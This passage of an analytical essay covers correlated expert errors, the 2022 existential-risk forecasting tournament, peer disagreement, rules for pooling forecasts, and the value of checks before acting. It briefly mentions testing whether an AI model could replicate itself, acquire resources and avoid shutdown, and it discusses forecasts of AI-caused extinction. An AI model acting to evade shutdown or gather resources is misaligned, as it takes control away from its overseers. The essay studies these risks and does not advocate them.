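Each expert's error has a part that all the experts share and a part that is theirs alone. Averaging their forecasts reduces only the second part, which limits how much adding experts can help. The shared part also doesn't affect the spread of the answers, so ten experts who all trust the same mistaken figure may agree closely and look very precise.

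Experts in the same field often give similar answers. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. These figures should not go straight into the formula, which uses the correlation between experts' errors, because answers can also match when the experts are all correct. Broomell and Budescu's model treats each opinion as a weighted average of pieces of evidence plus noise. It implies that two doctors who rely on entirely different tests will still have correlated opinions if the tests tend to agree. It also implies that noise lowers the correlation, so a careless expert may look more independent than a careful one.

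### Reviewers with the same blind spot

The same problem affects people who look for flaws. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 percent. Now suppose that half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot, a type of flaw that neither would ever notice. The blind spot covers 5 percent of all flaws. Each reviewer also misses about 5.3 percent of the remaining flaws, independently of the other, so the share that both miss is

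0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3 percent. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would bring it down only to 5.01 percent.

This weakens the earlier calculation, in which two checks reduced a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw to 1 in 100,000. With the shared blind spot, two reviewers reduce it only to about 1 in 19,000, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring it below 1 in 20,000. Replacing the second reviewer with someone who misses 30 percent of flaws, but independently of the first, would be better because the two together would miss only 3 percent.

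### The missile-defense experiment

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests.

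Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million further tests and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of those 1,255 tests, eight programs failed at once.

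Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Contact between the students can't explain this, since each shared fault that Knight and Leveson analyzed appeared in programs from both universities.

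Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students objected that the experiment used a small problem, inadequate testing and a "casual" programming process. They also pointed out that identical faults had been rare in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. They also noted that UCLA had never tested for independence. Programs with quite different faults can fail on the same difficult input, so counting identical faults does not test for independence. A NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, later collected the same type of data from 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected independence.

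Knight and Leveson had much better evidence than their critics on whether failures were independent. Whether stricter methods would make shared failures rarer was harder to settle. Two decades later, Lyu, who had been one of the critics, and his coauthors Cai and Vouk still called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

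The extra programs did reduce failures. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, a single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while a majority of three failed 4 times in 100,000, about 17 times less often. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate for the three would have been about 1 in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify this assumption for much smaller probabilities. The same difficulty applies to the three-layer argument about black holes.

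### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate modelers usually build on code from earlier models and borrow components from other groups. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models and sorted them into 12 main families. Models in the same family often behaved alike. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) had found similar relationships by comparing models' output rather than their code.

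Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 models in simulating twentieth-century climate and estimated that the collection was worth between 7.5 and 9 independent models. By the formula above, an average correlation of about 0.09 is enough to reduce 24 models to the equivalent of 8 independent ones. The estimate leaves out any error common to all 24, because they subtracted the shared part before comparing the rest.

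The case for global warming rests on several kinds of evidence, so shared ancestry among climate models does not make it weak. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020) estimated how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles by combining evidence from ancient climates, the warming since the nineteenth century, and studies of physical processes such as cloud formation. A mistake in reconstructing the temperature of the last ice age would not affect modern thermometer readings, so agreement between these kinds of evidence is worth more than agreement between two models that simulate clouds the same way.

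### When is a consensus evidence?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman used the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a listener knows the guru's opinion, the followers' opinions add nothing, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. In general, the weight of a second expert's agreement depends on a ratio:

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

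A second expert's agreement is stronger evidence the more likely it is when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. If the second expert would agree 80 percent of the time if the first were right and 20 percent if the first were wrong, agreement quadruples the odds that the first is right. If the second expert uses the first one's data, the figures might be 95 and 80 percent, and agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Agreement from an expert who simply follows the first leaves the odds unchanged, because it is equally likely either way.

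Adam Elga, in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), holds that a further opinion should move someone only as far as they consider it independent of the opinions they have already taken into account. Jennifer Lackey objects in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people who get a belief from the same source may still have judged for themselves whether the source is reliable and whether anything counts against it. If they have, the number of people who agree matters. Lackey is right that a further opinion based on a shared source can still add some evidence. But people who examine the same source can catch only the errors that can be detected by examining it, so the tenth such person adds very little. Elga can accept most of Lackey's objection if independence is a matter of degree.

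The 38 scientists who warned about mirror bacteria wrote one analysis together, so their signatures do not count as 38 independent checks. Still, an immunologist and an ecologist on the same team would notice different mistakes, which makes the paper more trustworthy than one by 38 immunologists.

Agreement among experts is most convincing when they used different methods and data and had different incentives. Incentives matter because people who want the same answer tend to stop looking for errors at the same point. Approval from one physicist who hoped to refute a safety argument supports it more than approval from several who had waited years for the experiment. Different methods are less useful if one person applies them all. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, averaged people's estimates of correlations and found that adding experts usually improved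 accuracy more than having the same expert use additional methods.

Finnur Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018) that a few dissenters can make a consensus more credible, because some dissent is a sign that experts in the field think for themselves and that the majority probably did not just defer to others. He has also argued that experts should rely on their own judgment even when deferring to colleagues would make them more accurate, because outsiders learn more from a consensus of people who did not defer.

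Seeing each other's estimates can make individual experts more accurate but their average less accurate. Suppose ten people form independent estimates of equal quality, and one of them publishes first. Each of the others then reports the midpoint between the published number and their own estimate. This halves the variance of each of their errors, so all nine become more accurate. But the average of the ten reports is now worth only about three independent estimates, because more than half of its weight falls on the first number. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a similar tension between voters' independence and their competence.

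### Who had seen whose numbers?

Aird (2020) compiled a database of existential risk estimates and warned that they "are unlikely to be very independent", since many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures or talked at length. Some entries are explicitly linked. Dave Denkenberger's model put the yearly loss of humanity's long-term potential from the risk of nuclear war at about 0.29 percent, and the next entry, 0.051 percent, comes from Anders Sandberg's adaptation of the same model. One 2008 conference survey supplied the median estimate for total extinction risk as well as separate medians for AI, pandemics, nanotechnology and nuclear war.

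The database also gives a simple average of eight estimates of total risk, 18.2 percent per century. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the eight would be worth about 1.8 independent estimates. Nobody has measured that correlation, and nobody can without outcomes to compare the estimates with. The average would be hard to interpret even if the errors were independent, because some of the estimates cover extinction and one covers the survival of present civilization.

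A forecaster can see someone else's estimate and still reach their own. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10 percent over a century. In a direct response, James Fodor put it at 0.05 percent, though his figure covered only one route to disaster. Fodor would not have made his estimate without Ord's, but he was looking for weaknesses in Ord's argument. If a critic like that had ended up near 10 percent, the agreement would have been better evidence than a similar figure from someone who already shared Ord's outlook.

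### Do AI checkers add independence?

AI makes it easy to add more checkers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with multiple versions of the same program, now that language models can write them. A reader could likewise ask several models to review a forecast, but the models may well make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

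*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on classifying how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation, and using only one model from each family did not help. Panels of people were equivalent to roughly twice as many independent votes, but that comparison favors people somewhat because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

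The result closest to existential risk comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, so the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. For human forecasters, the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5. Some correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters who independently give 70 percent to an event that doesn't happen all make the same error. But if the human figures come from comparable questions, this effect can't explain the whole difference between the models and people.

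Using models from different companies seems to be a weak remedy for shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, using simple readouts of the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of readout, that share rose slightly.

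Researchers have found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models each accept both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share a mistake. The test misses consistent errors, such as when both models accept only the false statement. A forecast that rests on a widely repeated but wrong assumption would probably pass this test.

AI models are more useful for raising objections than for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote discarded correct minority answers that a person following up every disagreement might have found. Litvak's AI reviewers likewise caught more planted errors together than the best one did alone. Someone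 checking a forecast of catastrophe should therefore investigate an objection even if only one model raises it. But the errors that all of Litvak's reviewers missed were omissions, so someone with other data or a different method should still look for mechanisms the forecast leaves out.

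## What should one believe when experts disagree about extinction?

When experts disagree about extinction, at least some of them are wrong, and an outsider who can't wait for the outcome has to decide what to believe. Even if the experts agreed, they could all be wrong if they shared data. The largest organized attempt to resolve such a disagreement through debate was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, but few participants changed their minds.

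### The 2022 tournament

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. Everyone first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning, revising their forecasts as they went.

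The organizers could not pay forecasters for being right about 2100, so they offered money for accurate short-term forecasts, persuasive written arguments, and correct predictions of other participants' answers. This last reward gives people a reason to think hard about a question that will not resolve for decades, but it can't expose a mistake that everyone shares.

A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The medians for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The medians for AI, for which the experts are all AI specialists, come from a later report from the same institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

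| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Even the most active participants mostly kept their views. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so part of the disagreement seems to come from general outlook rather than anything specific to AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Alexander quotes, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He met nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and could not get skeptical superforecasters to look closely at recent progress in AI. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, but when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most still didn't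 want to change their forecasts.

How a question is asked can affect people's estimates more than any argument. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. The institute then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. Experts probably have firmer views than the public, but the tournament did not include the same test for them, so it is unclear how much being asked for a percentage affected their 6 percent estimate.

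### Should people who disagree split the difference?

Philosophers usually study a simpler case, in which two epistemic peers, people with the same evidence and equal competence, reach different conclusions. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally reliable in the past, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has a good reason to think the other made the mistake, so each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own.

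Elga defends this conclusion, known as the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He points out that someone who favored their own answer in every such dispute would eventually conclude they were the better calculator without having checked a single answer.

The main objection to the equal weight view is that it doesn't account for how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a 3 percent chance of extinction. One forecaster weighs it properly and arrives at 3 percent, while another makes a mistake and arrives at 25 percent. If both move to 14 percent, the first forecaster has abandoned a well-supported estimate because of the other's mistake. Thomas Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that what each person should believe still depends on the original evidence as well as on the fact that a peer disagrees. On this view, the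 forecaster who made the mistake should move further, and two people who both misread the evidence don't become reasonable just because they agree.

Kelly is probably right about what would be reasonable, but his view is hard to apply. Each forecaster believes they are the one who reasoned well, so the one who most needs to revise their forecast has no way of knowing it.

Some philosophers defend holding firm, at least in some disputes. David Enoch argues in *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) that nobody can treat their own judgment as just one source of evidence among many, because they need it to assess the other sources. Good reasons for a belief are also reasons to think that anyone who denies it has made a mistake. People also know things about themselves that they can't be sure of in a peer, such as that they weren't tired or joking. But a person who denies the moon landings can reason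 the same way. On a question that never resolves, nothing will correct them, and Elga's complaint about the self-appointed better calculator applies in full.

Philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself, so defenders who applied it to that disagreement would have to give up some of their confidence in it. Elga concedes in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* that no coherent policy can recommend abandoning itself, so a rule for handling disagreement has to exempt disagreements about the rule.

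Alexander's reaction to the tournament was roughly what Kelly recommends. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, far above both groups' estimates. He accepted that it would be hypocritical to want people who reject vaccines to trust experts if he refused to himself. But he found the skeptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, too weak to justify full deference. He moved to between 20 and 25 percent, about a third of the way to the experts' 3 percent. He also noted that the experts and superforecasters had refused to move towards each other.

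When two equally reliable friends disagree about their shares of a restaurant bill, splitting the difference seems clearly right. It is much less obvious who counts as a peer, meaning someone equally likely to be right, on questions about extinction. Elga allows that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate disagree about so many related matters that neither side considers the other a peer. The same seems true of people who disagree about AI risk.

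### What divides the two sides?

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The participants were 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The researchers recruited the concerned group starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, participants wrote to each other on a forum and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

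The skeptics and the concerned group both estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public were reacting to AI, not to the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

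The participants and organizers proposed about 250 candidates for a crux, a question that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

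A crux can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is. If they agree, the possible increases and decreases in each side's forecast cancel out. A good crux therefore has to be a near-term question on which the two sides already make different predictions, and they had few of those.

The skeptics and the concerned group agreed on more than their estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. They disagreed largely about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans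 as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

These dates came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. This group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics doubted were much use in forecasting.

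The equal weight view is hard to apply when experts also disagree about how far to trust long arguments and which parts of history to learn from. Christensen wants each side to judge the other's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute, but in that case they have little left to judge with.

The two sides may still agree on what to do. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity dies just as they would to a 25 percent chance. If people's estimates are all above the threshold for action, they don't need to settle which one is right before acting.

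### Choosing between experts without being one

Most people have no estimate of their own and want to know which experts to trust. Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the number of experts on each side, what other authorities think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice often can't judge an argument's technical premises, but Goldman suggests that they can notice who answers objections and who avoids them. That test would help identify a crank, but it doesn't show which side to trust here, since both engaged with the other's case for weeks.

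Counting experts is useful only if they reached their views independently. According to figures in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Superforecasters are also a small community, and its members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Both groups may also have anchored on the same numbers, because the tournament's reading material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5 percent.

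Credentials help little in deciding whom to believe, because nobody is an expert in every subject that a forecast of extinction depends on. A machine-learning researcher knows how AI models work, but not how governments would respond to a dangerous one or how hard it would be to kill people on remote islands. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years.

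Both sides may also be biased. titotal suggests that AI safety researchers may be motivated to believe that they are saving humanity rather than just fixing software, while "normalcy bias" leads other people to expect the future to resemble the present. Selection could also skew expert opinion towards concern, even if no individual is biased, because people who think the risk from AI is negligible seldom make a career of studying it. This is a reason to expect the experts' median to be too high, but it doesn't show by how much.

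Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still look at the sky on the predicted day. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favor a forecaster who gave a 0.4 percent chance of extinction by then over one who gave 3 percent by a factor of only 0.996/0.97, or about 1.03. A novice therefore has to judge the forecasters by their predictions about other things.

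### How the forecasts have scored

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

The groups made different mistakes in different fields. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, across this question and the three language-model tests described earlier, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent.

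The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, although the specialists in the two fields were mostly different people.

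People who worry a great deal about AI can forecast its progress well over short periods. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 that 421 people made in an AI Digest survey. About three-quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to outdo human workers at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
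|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents were roughly right about most of the tests, but they greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so even within this group the results did not show whose long-run view was better.

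By the autumn of 2026, most forecasts of AI progress looked too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Most people on a forecasting panel that Todd had joined expected that, by the end of 2026, AI would complete with 80 percent reliability software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April.

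The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, which its AI agents had found. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd had also expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

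Todd had publicly argued that AI would advance quickly and was scoring a contest he had taken part in. But he reports his own misses, and other people can look up most of the results. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

### Does accuracy about AI progress carry over to extinction?

The tournament's organizers wanted to see whether participants who predicted the near future accurately held a particular view of the long-term risks. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned a few months before the tournament that the subject offers slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

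Still, the superforecasters' poor record on AI should somewhat lower an outsider's trust in them relative to the experts. Suppose the outsider initially trusts the two groups equally. The experts gave each of the tournament's four AI results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results mostly reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, so a combined ratio of about 3 in the experts' favor is more reasonable than the 65 or so obtained by multiplying the four ratios. A ratio of 65 would be close to decisive, but it assumes that the results were independent.

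The outsider would then give the experts 75 percent of the weight and the superforecasters 25 percent. The weighted average of their estimates for extinction from AI (3 and 0.38 percent) would rise from 1.7 to 2.3 percent. Even this small increase assumes that skill at forecasting AI test scores carries over completely to forecasting extinction.

The superforecasters' error about AI progress probably carries over only in part to their extinction forecasts, because most of their disagreement with the experts is about what happens once powerful AI exists. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent, compared with 0.225 percent for extinction from AI without it. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. The assumption reduced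 the gap from about ninefold to sixfold, so superforecasters who fully corrected their view of AI progress would still be much less worried than the experts.

The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and that assumption has failed badly for AI's abilities. If it also produced their low estimates of extinction risk, those estimates deserve less trust. This is the best argument for judging extinction forecasts by the forecasters' record on other questions. But the same assumption has worked well so far for GDP, employment and climate technology. The record is therefore a reason to give the experts' estimate of extinction risk somewhat more weight, but it does not confirm that estimate.

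AI forecasters don't settle what to believe when experts disagree about extinction. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But researchers still have to learn how quickly that skill declines on other kinds of question, and extinction is about as far from an ordinary question as possible.

### When the pooling rule decides

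Someone who gives two forecasters equal weight still has to choose how to combine their numbers. Suppose one puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent, and a government will act if the chance is above 7 percent. If it uses the ordinary average, which is 10.5 percent, it will act.

A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Forecasts of 1 and 20 percent correspond to odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101, and 1 to 4, or 0.25. The square root of their product is about 0.0503, which converts to a probability of 0.0503/1.0503, or 4.8 percent. The government doesn't act under this rule, even though the forecasts are the same.

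The two rules respond very differently to the lower number:

| Forecasts | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0% and 20% | 10% | 0% |

An average is almost the same whether a skeptic says 1 percent or 0.12 percent, so a single high estimate can push it over the threshold whatever the skeptic says. The geometric mean is more sensitive to that difference, but it becomes zero if anyone answers zero. This is a practical problem, since 7 of 163 participants in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. The median avoids this problem in a large group, but with only two forecasts it is the same as the average.

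Unlike the average, the geometric mean handles new evidence consistently. If both forecasters learn something that multiplies the odds of extinction by ten, the geometric mean gives 33 percent whether they update before or after pooling their forecasts. The average gives 40 percent if they update first and 54 percent if they pool first.

The better rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they share an understanding of the danger but have each made small errors in judging the odds, the geometric mean is a sensible way to cancel those errors. If their views of the danger are incompatible and one is roughly right, the average is better. It is then the same calculation as the formula for argument failure, which weights the probability under each view by the chance that the view is correct. The adversarial collaboration suggests that the dispute over AI comes mostly from incompatible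 views. A reasonable compromise is to take the geometric mean within each camp, leaving out answers of exactly zero, and then average the two results.

The forecasters need not get equal weight. With the average, the pooled estimate passes 7 percent once the forecaster who said 20 percent gets at least 32 percent of the weight. With the geometric mean, that forecaster needs about 63 percent. A government pooling such forecasts should choose the rule before it sees them, because afterwards everyone will know which rule produces the decision they want.

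## When is it worth delaying action for another check?

A government that has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to decide whether to act or wait for another check. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000,000 units, and a preventive measure that halves the risk costs 10,000 of the same units. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of 500,000p. This exceeds the measure's cost when p is above 2 percent, so the action threshold is 2 percent.

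Suppose also that a warning forecast is 60 percent likely to be sound. The risk is 8 percent if the forecast is sound and 0.5 percent if it isn't, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 5 percent. Acting at once prevents an expected loss of 25,000 at a cost of 10,000, for a net gain of 15,000.

Suppose reviewers could find out instantly, for free and without error, whether the forecast is sound. If it is, the government acts and gains 40,000 − 10,000 = 30,000. If it isn't, the measure would prevent a loss of only 2,500, so the government doesn't spend the 10,000. The average gain is 0.6 × 30,000 = 18,000, compared with 15,000 from acting without the check. The value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding, is therefore 3,000 units.

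Real checks take time, and the danger continues in the meantime. If waiting loses a share d of the measure's benefit (the expected loss it would prevent), waiting for the perfect check is worth

0.6 × (40,000 × (1 − d) − 10,000)

The value of waiting for the check falls to 15,000, the same as acting now, when d, the share lost to delay, is 12.5 percent. If the danger is spread evenly over ten years, a delay of 15 months loses about that much, so a check is worth waiting for if it takes one year but not if it takes two. If the same danger is spread over two years, the longest delay worth accepting is three months.

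### Why free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chance of winning from the jockey's name alone or from everything known about the race. Each probability is correct for the evidence behind it, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that it leads to better decisions on average.

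People who decide before seeing a result have to choose one action for every possible result, while people who wait can choose the best action for each. The worked example shows the difference, with each entry multiplied by its probability:

| Choice | Forecast sound | Forecast unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 18,000 | −3,000 | 15,000 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice in each case | 18,000 | 0 | 18,000 |

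The bottom total is never lower than the best of the totals above it. If the same choice is best in every column, the two are equal and the check is worth nothing. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

The proof assumes that the check takes no time or resources, that it doesn't alter the danger, and that people respond rationally to what they learn. All three assumptions can fail when the check concerns a catastrophe. Checking can use up time needed to act. Building a mirror bacterium to find out whether it is harmless would create the danger the test was meant to assess. And a government that has already made up its mind gains nothing from a check, however good. Bostrom (2026) makes this point about testing advanced AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that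 a test's value depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the result.

### Why higher stakes can make a check worthless

If the catastrophe in the example were ten times worse, the action threshold would fall to 0.2 percent. The government should then act even if the forecast is unsound, because the remaining risk of 0.5 percent is above the threshold, so the check has no value for this decision. If instead the measure costs 22,000 units, acting at once gains only 3,000, and the government has much more to lose from a false alarm. It should then check first, even if the delay loses up to 32.5 percent of the measure's benefit.

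| Cost of catastrophe | Cost of measure | Action threshold | Value of a perfect check | Largest loss from delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2% | 3,000 | 12.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 4.4% | 7,800 | 32.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 5% | 9,000 | 37.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 6% | 6,000 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 45,000 | 9% | 0 | None |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0 | None |
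| 10,000,000 | 220,000 | 4.4% | 78,000 | 32.5% |

With a catastrophe of 1,000,000 units, the check is worth most when the threshold equals the current estimate of 5 percent, because the government then has no clear reason to prefer either choice. The check is worth nothing when the measure costs 45,000, since even a sound forecast wouldn't justify acting. A catastrophe of 10,000,000 units calls for no check before a cheap measure but a long one before an expensive measure, so high stakes alone don't show how much verification a warning needs. These calculations need probabilities that people trust, which forecasts of catastrophe often lack.

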